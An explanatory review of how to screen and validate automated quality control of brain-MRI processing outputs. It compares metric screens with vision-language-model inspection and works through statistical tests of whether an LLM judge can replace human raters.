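Suppose a screen flags a share d₁ of faulty outputs, and inspection rejects a share d₂ of the faulty outputs it receives. Both stages must catch a faulty output for the system to reject it, so the system's detection rate is d₁ × d₂. Both stages must also wrongly fail a good output for the system to reject it, so if their false-fail rates are f₁ and f₂, the overall false-fail rate is f₁ × f₂. Both formulas assume the stages make mistakes independently.

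In an invented set of 1,000 outputs, 100 are faulty. The screen flags 80 of the faulty outputs and 90 of the 900 good ones. Inspection then rejects 90 percent of the flagged outputs that are faulty and 10 percent of those that are good. The two stages together have a detection rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a false-fail rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Rule | Inspections | Faults missed | Good outputs rejected | Kappa | AC1 |
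|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Fail whatever the metrics flag | 0 | 20 | 90 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Inspect everything | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage screening | 170 | 28 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Two-stage screening has the best kappa and AC1 by a wide margin, but it misses nearly three times as many faults as inspecting everything. The screen never flagged 20 of the 28 missed faults, so even a perfect inspector would have missed those. The model inspected the other eight and passed them.

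The coefficients rise because good outputs far outnumber faulty ones. Compared with inspecting everything, two-stage screening makes 18 more mistakes on faulty outputs and 81 fewer on good ones. At these error rates, it raises observed agreement whenever fewer than a third of the outputs are faulty. Leaving aside the cost of inspection, inspecting everything is better if missing a fault does more than 4.5 times as much harm as losing a good output.

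In practice, the stages are unlikely to be independent, because a gross fault tends both to shift a metric and to be easy to see. Dependence makes little difference to the number of missed faults in the example. The inspector would pass ten of the 100 faulty outputs if it received them all. The system misses 20 faults if the screen flags none of those ten, and 30 if it flags all of them.

The number of good outputs rejected is much less certain, because a person with an unusual but healthy brain may stand out on the metrics and also look wrong to the model. If the 90 good outputs that the screen flags are the same 90 that the model would reject without the screen, the model still rejects them all, and the screen only adds missed faults.

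### What happened in one NEXUS run

Han and colleagues describe an ADHD-200 run in which NEXUS aligned functional scans from 136 people to a standard template. It then measured how well the template's brightness predicted each scan's brightness and how much the two brain masks overlapped. This screen flagged 40 low-scoring scans. The vision-language model inspected them and rejected one because its size did not match the template.

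The other 96 scans passed without visual inspection at this stage. NEXUS had inspected ten of the 136 in an earlier pilot, so at least 86 were never inspected after alignment.

The screen was meant to flag the worst 15 percent of the 136 scans, but it flagged 40, or 29 percent. It probably took about 20 scans for each metric, and the two lists had almost no scans in common. Two random lists of that length would share about three. This lack of overlap is harmless if nearly all the scans were well aligned, because the rankings would then reflect ordinary differences between people. If many scans were badly aligned, at least one metric was a poor guide to alignment.

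The single rejection could mean either that the scans were good or that the model was lenient, and the run produced no visual verdicts on the 96. Human raters also judged a sample of outputs from this checkpoint, drawn from five NEXUS runs, and failed between 3 and 13 percent of them. That sample may have included worse pipelines than this one, but those failures are a reason to look at some of the 96.

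Screening also saved little money here. An ADHD-200 run averaged $9.01 in model fees, including planning and programming, so another 96 inspections would probably have added little to that. Screening makes more sense when people inspect the outputs. When a model inspects them, the main benefit of screening is that fewer good outputs fail.

### Do metrics flag what raters reject?

A screen is useful only if its metrics pick out the outputs that a rater would reject. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* (Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,438 raw structural scans, mostly of older adults, including people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. It compared visual verdicts with the verdicts of two widely used programs, MRIQC and CAT12. MRIQC computes 68 quality metrics, and a classifier trained on 1,102 scans from autism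 research uses them to estimate the probability that a scan is bad. CAT12 grades each scan from A+ to F for noise, uneven brightness and resolution, and the researchers rejected scans graded C minus or below.

| | Scans passed | Kappa with visual verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual check | 92.9% | |
| MRIQC | 91.8% | 0.30 |
| CAT12 | 97.3% | 0.28 |

MRIQC passed nearly the same share of scans as the raters, but often passed different scans. The pass rates and kappa together imply that MRIQC rejected only about 38 percent of the scans that raters rejected, and CAT12 only about 21 percent. A vision-language model that inspected only the scans MRIQC rejected could therefore catch at most about 38 percent of the scans that raters rejected, no matter how well it could zoom in.

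The visual verdicts are an imperfect standard. A single rater judged one dataset, while two analysts judged another and discussed their disagreements. For ADNI, the researchers counted grade 3 as a rejection, although ADNI's own analysts treat it as acceptable. Two experts in one laboratory reached a kappa of only 0.40 on raw scans, so a metric is unlikely to agree much better with verdicts like these.

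A stricter threshold can make a screen flag more faults, but the right threshold differs between datasets. MRIQC normally rejects a scan when its probability of being bad is at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced the share of scans it passed from 92 to 76 percent overall, and from 96 to 61 percent in one group of 223 scans, although raters had passed 97 percent of that group. Raising the threshold to 0.6, which is more lenient, increased kappa in the same group from 0.52 to 0.72. A stricter threshold could still be sensible for a screen, because inspection can clear the good scans it flags, but many more scans would need inspection.

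The metrics contain more information than the standard thresholds use. Bhalerao and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict visual verdicts from both programs' metrics. On 483 test scans, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad scans rejected and the share of good scans passed) was 87.7 percent, compared with 71.6 for MRIQC and 56.9 for CAT12. Only 33 of the test scans were bad, and the researchers chose the number of metrics that did best on the test scans, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. When they trained on all sites but one and tested on the site left out, the average fell to 78.2 percent. A laboratory with a new scanner would probably get a result closer to this lower figure.

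### The case for looking at everything

In *Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that someone should look at every output. In semi-automated checks, people review only the scans that the metrics flag, so they can rescue good scans but never see the bad ones that the metrics pass. To make full inspection practical, they built an app that flips quickly through ready-made pictures, each with three slices from three directions. The app marks every output as a pass unless the rater presses a button to change it.

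One rater used the app on raw scans from a study of ageing, and the researchers compared the verdicts with those of MRIQC's classifier:

| | MRIQC: pass | MRIQC: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: pass | 1,554 | 4 | 1,558 |
| Rater: reject | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1,555 | 5 | 1,560 |

MRIQC and the rater agreed on 99.7 percent of scans, and AC1 is 0.997. But the rater rejected only two scans, and MRIQC passed one of them, which had visible motion artifacts. Kappa is 0.28, almost the same as in Bhalerao and colleagues' much more varied sample. All four scans that only MRIQC rejected had features typical of older brains, such as large fluid-filled spaces. These brains were healthy but unusual enough to stand out on the metrics.

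Looking at all 1,560 scans took 10 minutes and 36 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds each, whereas Chen and colleagues report 17 minutes per scan for skull stripping. At 0.4 seconds per scan, a rater may be able to spot severe motion or a missing half of the brain, but would probably overlook a sliver of missing cortex. Two rejected scans are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody checked how many faults the rater missed.

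Quick viewing suits some outputs better than others. When four raters used the app on samples that included previously rejected outputs, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was above 0.8 for a program that divides the brain into regions, but only 0.31 for preprocessing reports, which pack many plots and images into one picture.

### Faults that the whole group shares

A screen that compares outputs with one another can't detect a fault that affects them all equally. Suppose a software error adds 50 millilitres of scalp to every brain mask. Each volume rises by 50 millilitres, and so do the quartiles. The interquartile range stays the same, so the outlier limits also rise by 50 and the rule flags the same masks as before.

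Flagging the worst 15 percent works slightly better, because the model receives some of the masks. It may reject all of them for including scalp, while the other 85 percent pass with the same fault. When nearly every flagged output fails for the same reason, it makes sense to stop and inspect the rest.

NEXUS inspects every output in its small pilots, which gives some protection against shared faults. One pilot caught the pipeline whose ten sample scans all failed at alignment. If NEXUS had run the full dataset through that pipeline without a pilot, the screen would have compared badly aligned scans with each other. A pilot of ten is less useful for rarer faults, because a fault that affects 5 percent of outputs has only a 40 percent chance of appearing in the sample.

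Shared faults are common in diffusion MRI, which maps nerve fibres by measuring how water moves in many directions. Each scan comes with a list of the directions measured. *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in this list often affect an entire dataset. The most common error is swapping left and right, which makes the software reconstruct fibres at the wrong angle in every brain. The paper recommends checking a few trial runs before processing the rest.

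A fixed standard, such as a range of volumes from an earlier, carefully checked dataset, could also reveal a fault that shifts the whole group's measurements. But a new scanner or older patients can shift the measurements too, as MRIQC's uneven results across datasets suggest. A person would still have to look at some of the outputs to find out why the measurements changed.

### Failures inherited from earlier stages

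An output can also look normal when the data it was made from are bad. In the same 2026 study, Kim and colleagues checked seven processing pipelines on 18,328 diffusion scans from 10,806 people. The raw scans had already passed a visual check. They recorded whether each output passed inspection and whether the earlier steps it depended on had passed. In every pipeline with earlier steps, a "non-trivial" proportion of outputs passed even though a step they depended on had failed.

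One such output was a connectome, a table of estimated connection strengths between brain regions. It looked reasonable, but the preprocessing report showed problem slices in the middle of the brain through most of the recording. Another connectome looked acceptable but came from a scan with only 12 diffusion measurements, fewer than researchers normally use. An earlier map from that scan was visibly poor.

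Earlier failures are easier to see in the output of some programs than others. TractSeg, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, relies heavily on the preprocessed scan, so a preprocessing failure often leaves a bundle thin or empty. A program that estimates brain age uses simpler maps, in which the same failure may not show. It outputs a single number, so there is no image to inspect, and a wrong age can be plausible.

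Neither metrics nor a zoom tool applied to the last output will reliably find these failures. An output has to be marked as failed if anything it depends on has failed. NEXUS does part of this by excluding anyone whose scan fails at any step. But it passes any early output that its screen didn't flag, so a fault the screen misses can continue through the pipeline unnoticed.

Each added checkpoint is another chance to reject a good scan. If three checkpoints each wrongly fail 10 percent of good scans, independently, a study loses 27 percent of them. If each wrongly fails 1 percent, the rate for two-stage screening in the invented example, the study loses 3 percent. This is an advantage of two-stage screening in a long pipeline, particularly when the people with unusual scans are the patients the study needs.

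### What it costs to catch more

We can use the same 1,000 outputs to compare ways of catching the faults that two-stage screening misses. Suppose a person can also inspect outputs, has the same error rates as the model, and makes mistakes independently of the model and the metrics.

| Rule | Model inspections | Human inspections | Faults missed | Good outputs rejected | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
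| Two-stage screening | 170 | 0 | 28 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Fail on either signal | 830 | 0 | 2 | 171 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Two-stage plus random audit | 170 | 83 | 26 | 17 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Person settles disagreements | 1,000 | 188 | 5 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Rejecting any output that either the metrics or the model flags means the model only needs to inspect the 830 that the metrics pass. This rule catches 98 of the 100 faults but also rejects 19 percent of the good outputs. It could suit a project that has plenty of spare data or can easily reprocess rejected scans.

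In the random audit, the person inspects a tenth of the 830 outputs that the screen did not flag. These 83 outputs contain about two of the 20 unflagged faults, so the audit catches few of the faults that the screen missed. It is useful mainly for estimating how many faults the screen misses, which would otherwise be unknown. The sample has to be random, because choosing the outputs with the strangest metrics would only repeat the screen.

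A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty, with about a 12 percent chance that the 83 outputs contain no faults. As a rule of thumb, if a careful reviewer finds no faults in n randomly chosen outputs, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true fault rate is no higher than 3/n. For 83 outputs that is 3.6 percent, or about 30 faults among the 830. The reviewer also has to be more careful than in routine inspection. Someone who wrongly rejects 10 percent of good outputs would reject about ten of the 83, eight of them by mistake, and make the screen look far worse than it is.

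Letting a person settle disagreements gives the best balance in the table. The model inspects every output, and the person sees only the 188 on which the model and the metrics disagree. Missed faults fall from 28 to 5. AC1 stays at 0.96, so a study that reported only AC1 would show no benefit from the extra work.

This result assumes that the signals make independent mistakes. When both are wrong about an output, they agree and the person never sees it. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a different task. Four language models each extracted 22 facts from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging, and the researchers compared the answers with an expert reference.

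All four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. Of these shared answers, 14.2 percent did not match the reference exactly, and 4.7 percent were still wrong after reviewers allowed for differences in wording. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy for simple facts, where 96.6 percent of unanimous answers matched exactly, than for facts that required judgement about a study's methods, where only eight of 21 did.

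The researchers then estimated the effect of several rules for deciding which answers people should check:

| Answers accepted without review | Share of all items | Exact-match error among them |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree, simple facts only | 26.3% | 3.4% |
| All four models agree | 45.6% | 14.2% |
| At least three models agree | 62.2% | 23.0% |

They also tried accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agreed, and fully reviewing the rest. This cut the estimated work by about 59 percent. The estimate assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, but nobody timed the reviewers.

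The models agreed with one another more than with the expert reference. Fleiss' kappa was 0.376 among the four models and 0.304 with the reference added as a fifth rater. Sanlier and colleagues take this as a sign of shared errors. Part of the gap comes from reference labels written in a different format, so the true overlap in errors may be smaller.

For brain masks, unanimity could be even less informative, because most masks pass. Three judges that each pass 90 percent of masks at random would unanimously pass 73 percent of them. Judges that receive the same nine slices will also all miss a fault between those slices, so the mask will never reach the person who settles disagreements. Another opinion on the same picture may not help even when the judges disagree. Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend opening ambiguous outputs in a full image viewer, where a person can scroll through the slices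 that the picture left out.

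## How would you test whether a judge can replace a human rater?

The worked examples of screening used invented error rates. Real rates depend on the judge, the data and the standard, so a team that wants to replace a rater has to measure them on its own outputs.

The test should also assess the judge on each checkpoint separately. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tried several models on pictures of skin lesions. The models were good enough to replace raters in describing a lesion's colours, but they struggled with its asymmetry and border irregularity. A judge of brain scans could likewise be reliable on alignment and poor on skull stripping.

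### Preparing the cases

The team first writes down what counts as a failure, chooses example scans, and gives both to the raters and the judge. Otherwise, a disagreement may only mean that they applied different rules. The example scans stay out of the test, and nobody changes the judge's instructions once the test begins, because instructions tuned on the test cases would make the judge look better than it is.

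At least three raters then judge every case independently. With only two, you can't tell which one is unusual when they disagree. The raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards the verdict.

The raters and the judge should start from the same picture, and if the judge can zoom in, the raters should be able to as well. Giving everyone the same evidence makes this a test of judgement. An experienced rater then checks each scan in a full viewer for faults that the picture hides. If the raters and the judge all pass a mask that the experienced rater fails after this check, the picture needs improving.

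The sample also needs plenty of faults. Suppose 120 randomly chosen masks include six faulty ones, and the judge catches all six. Its measured detection rate is 100 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 54 percent. A judge that catches only 54 percent of faults would still catch all six about 2.5 percent of the time, which is the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95 percent interval.

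| Faulty outputs in the sample | Interval if the judge catches all | Interval if it catches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 55% to 100% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% | 73% to 98% |
| 60 | 94% to 100% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 82% to 95% |

If 5 percent of masks are faulty, a team would have to inspect about 1,200 random masks to find 60 faults. The team can collect faults faster by adding masks that raters rejected in the past, masks with unusual metrics, and masks it has damaged on purpose. The damage should range from obvious to barely visible, and some of it should leave the metrics normal.

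The team then has to reweight the results to the natural failure rate. Suppose the sample has 60 faulty and 140 good masks, and the judge marks 54 of the faulty ones and 14 of the good ones as FAIL. Its kappa with the true labels is 0.77, and 79 percent of its FAIL verdicts are right. Among 1,000 ordinary masks, 50 of them faulty, the same error rates would produce 45 correct FAIL verdicts and 95 wrong ones. Kappa would be 0.43, and only 32 percent of FAIL verdicts would be right.

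The team also needs to weight the results if it chose some masks for their unusual metrics. If it took one in five of the flagged masks and one in 20 of the rest, each flagged mask should count five times and each of the others 20 times. Faults added deliberately have no natural frequency, so it is best to leave them out of the weighted totals and report how often the judge catches each kind.

### Running the judge with and without its tools

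The same model judges every case with its tools and again without them, using the same starting picture and instructions. Only cases where the verdict changes count toward the comparison. For example, the tools might help the judge catch five faults it otherwise misses but make it miss one it otherwise catches. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22 percent of the time. Even 60 faults may be too few to show a small benefit.

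Testing the metric screen takes no extra model calls. Once the judge has inspected every mask, the team can work out which masks would have failed if the judge had inspected only the flagged ones. The flagging thresholds must come from the ordinary dataset, because the sample contains so many faults that a rule flagging a fixed share of masks would miss too many of them.

Each version of the judge needs several runs, because a model can give different verdicts on the same case. Verdicts tend to vary more at higher temperatures, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. Taking a majority vote helps, but it can require many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*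 (2026), the majority needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

Repeated runs don't make the sample larger, since five runs on 60 faulty masks still test only 60 faults. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scored essays very consistently, but the best model's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained raters on only one of four essay sets.

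### Comparing the judge with the raters

The simplest test compares how often raters agree with one another and how often the judge agrees with them on the same cases. Medical researchers use this comparison to test whether two methods are interchangeable. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard set of images, then subtracted how often they agreed when one used a shorter set. If pairs of raters agree on 90 percent of masks and the judge agrees with a rater on 87 percent, the difference is three percentage points.

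The team needs to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept, and the whole confidence interval should fall within that limit. The back-pain study calculated its interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and redoing the calculation on each one. It sampled patients rather than individual vertebrae, because vertebrae from the same spine are not independent. A team with several scans per person should also sample by person.

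When a rater is scored against the raters' majority verdict, that rater's own vote shouldn't count towards the majority. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an algorithm with seven reviewers at detecting prolonged seizures in brain recordings. One reviewer's detection rate was 75 percent against the majority of all seven, but 60 percent against the majority of the other six. The algorithm's rate was 87.5 percent against the majority of all seven and 100 percent against the majority of the same six. There were only eight seizure cases by the first majority and five by the second, so none of these rates is precise.

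### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. For pass or fail verdicts from three raters, A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Leave out rater A. For each mask, score the judge by the share of the other two raters who gave the same verdict, and score A in the same way.
2. Work out the share of masks on which the judge scored at least as well as A, and the share on which A scored at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
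3. Subtract the judge's share from A's. Use a paired t-test to check whether the difference is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for B and C, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for testing three times.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

The allowance exists because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it at 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

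Suppose the judge and A tie on 90 of 100 masks. On the other ten, B and C side with the judge four times and with A six times. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.94 and A's is 0.96. The difference of 0.02 is significantly below 0.2, so the judge succeeds against A.

This test has a serious weakness for quality control, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. If ten of 100 masks are faulty and three experts each fail exactly those ten, a judge that passes every mask ties with each expert on 90 masks and loses on ten. The judge's share is 0.90 and each expert's is 1.00. The difference of 0.10 is significantly below 0.2, so the judge passes the test even though it caught none of the faults.

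Something similar happened with one of their datasets, in which experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89 percent of cases. The only model that passed on this measure without being given examples was Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s.

Their remedy weights the cases so that each verdict counts equally overall. In the example with the three experts, the ten faulty masks together then count as much as the 90 good ones. The judge's share falls to 0.50 while each expert's stays at 1.00, so the judge fails the test. The weighted version is the one to use for quality control.

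The recommended 50 to 100 cases are far too few if the cases are a random sample and faults are rare. At a 5 percent failure rate, 100 masks would contain about five faults.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that handles uneven verdicts better. It draws three human verdicts for each case, replaces one with the judge's, and compares chance-corrected agreement before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the cases. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if the raters' agreement is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56. In the example with three perfect experts, replacing one with the judge that passes everything would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.47, so the judge would fail.

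The new version also works when different people rate different cases. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. In their main comparison, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test passed the right models. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

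When raters barely agree, though, even a judge that answers at random can pass the test, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only if chance-corrected agreement among the raters is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect faults that both the raters and the judge miss. A team still needs to plant faults deliberately, because it knows the right verdict on those even if every rater misses them.

### Expert equivalence in engineering design

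Another approach is to test whether the judge's ratings are equivalent to an expert's. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, since it may find no difference just because there is too little data. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise. A common method, TOST, uses two one-sided tests to rule out ratings that are much too high or much too low.

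*AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2025) used TOST on ratings of 934 sketches of milk frothers. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The researchers built four single-look judges from vision-language models. Three of these judges received nine example designs with expert ratings. The best of the four used o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

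The researchers set aside 50 sketches to use as examples and tested the judges on about 875 of the rest. They ran each judge three times and applied nine criteria. One was that the average difference from an expert had to be within one point by TOST. Most of the others required the judge to come within 20 percent of the level of agreement between the two experts. These are the weighted kappas from the first run:

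| Quality | Two experts | Best judge with each expert | Novices with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 0.54 | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Creativity | 0.26 | 0.15, 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 0.35, 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Drawing quality | 0.33 | 0.31, 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.45 |

The o1 judge met eight or nine of the nine criteria for uniqueness in every run, but between two and four for usefulness. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the judge was equivalent to an expert for uniqueness and drawing quality, and that such judges could replace trained novices. I think the evidence is good for uniqueness but weaker for drawing quality, because the experts agreed so little about drawing quality that their level of agreement was easy to match.

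The equivalence test was also much too easy to pass. Two novices passed it even though their creativity ratings had kappas of −0.02 and −0.07 with the first expert. The test compares only average ratings, so a rater can score the wrong sketches highly and still pass. The same mistake with brain masks would be to approve a judge because it fails the same share of masks as a human rater, even if it fails different ones.

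Another criterion was too strict. It required no significant difference between the judge's ratings and an expert's, but the two experts differed significantly from each other on every quality except usefulness. The number of criteria a judge meets is therefore weak evidence that it can replace a human rater. The study also covered only one product and two experts.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

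A team that knows its judge's error rates can use them to estimate how many outputs are really faulty. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-fail rate and r the share of outputs that the judge fails. If the true failure rate is t, then r = td + (1 − t)f. Solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge fails 14 percent of masks, catches 90 percent of faults and wrongly fails 10 percent of good masks, the estimated share of faulty masks is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent, so the uncorrected figure was almost three times the corrected one.

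*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model judges and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in d and f. If the judge failed 140 of 1,000 new masks, and its error rates come from the test with 60 faulty and 140 good masks, the interval for the true failure rate runs from 0 to about 11 percent. With 1,000 good masks in the test, it would be about 2 to 9 percent, whereas adding more faulty masks would barely change it. This is because most new masks are good, so a small error in the estimated false-fail rate applies to hundreds of them. A test used to estimate a low failure rate therefore needs many good masks, as well as the many faulty ones needed to measure the detection rate.

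The formula can produce impossible rates when there are few labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates came from only three labelled cases on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. The formula also can't make up for missed problems if a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no problems in a batch of work by AI agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was still no higher than zero.

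The judge's error rates must also hold for the new outputs. If the judge catches 90 percent of the faults in the test but only 60 percent of natural ones, it will fail 12.5 percent of masks when 5 percent are faulty, and the formula will estimate that 3.1 percent are faulty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. d − f was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on the other's answers can make the worse model look better. A team comparing two skull-stripping programs should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

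### When missed faults matter more than agreement

Agreement treats a missed fault and a wrongly rejected output as equally bad. Suppose a rater catches 90 percent of faults and wrongly fails 10 percent of good masks, while a judge catches 80 percent and wrongly fails 4 percent. These would be the results for 1,000 masks, 50 of them faulty:

| | Faults missed | Good masks rejected | Kappa with the true labels |
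|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 5 | 95 | 0.43 |
| Judge | 10 | 38 | 0.60 |

The judge agrees better with the true labels than the rater does and rejects 57 fewer good masks, but it misses twice as many faults, five more than the rater. The rater is therefore the better choice if missing a fault does more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a good mask. That could well be true if doctors will use the mask to plan treatment, or if the team can easily rerun a rejected scan. In a large research study, where one bad mask hardly changes an average, the judge may be better.

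When missed faults are very harmful, the team should set a minimum detection rate before the test and require the whole confidence interval to lie above it. If the minimum is 80 percent, catching 54 of 60 faults (90 percent) is not enough, because the confidence interval starts at 79 percent. Agreement with raters, however high, should not override this requirement. The team should also test the raters on the same faults, because a judge that falls short of the minimum may still miss fewer faults than the raters do.

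This is also a reason to be careful with the allowance in the alternative annotator test. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance for experts because replacing them saves more money, though they also list the consequences of mistakes as a reason to choose a different value. A clinic may be paying for experts because mistakes are dangerous, in which case it should use a smaller allowance.

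### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. The company behind a model may update it without notice, which may change the verdicts even if the team's instructions stay the same. If the judge then starts failing more scans, the team will find it hard to tell whether the scans have got worse or the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing in a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The cases and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores suggests that the judge has changed. For brain masks, this set should include plenty of faults. The team should also have the judge rescore the set after any change to the instructions, the zoom tool or the program that draws the pictures, because each can affect a verdict.

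As with repeated runs, the team should compare the old and new versions of the judge case by case, not just by their totals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, and suggests a different response to each kind of change. If the new version has only become stricter or more lenient overall, an adjustment may be enough. If it ranks the cases differently, the team has to judge the old outputs again before comparing them with new ones. If it can no longer tell good outputs from bad, the team shouldn't use it.
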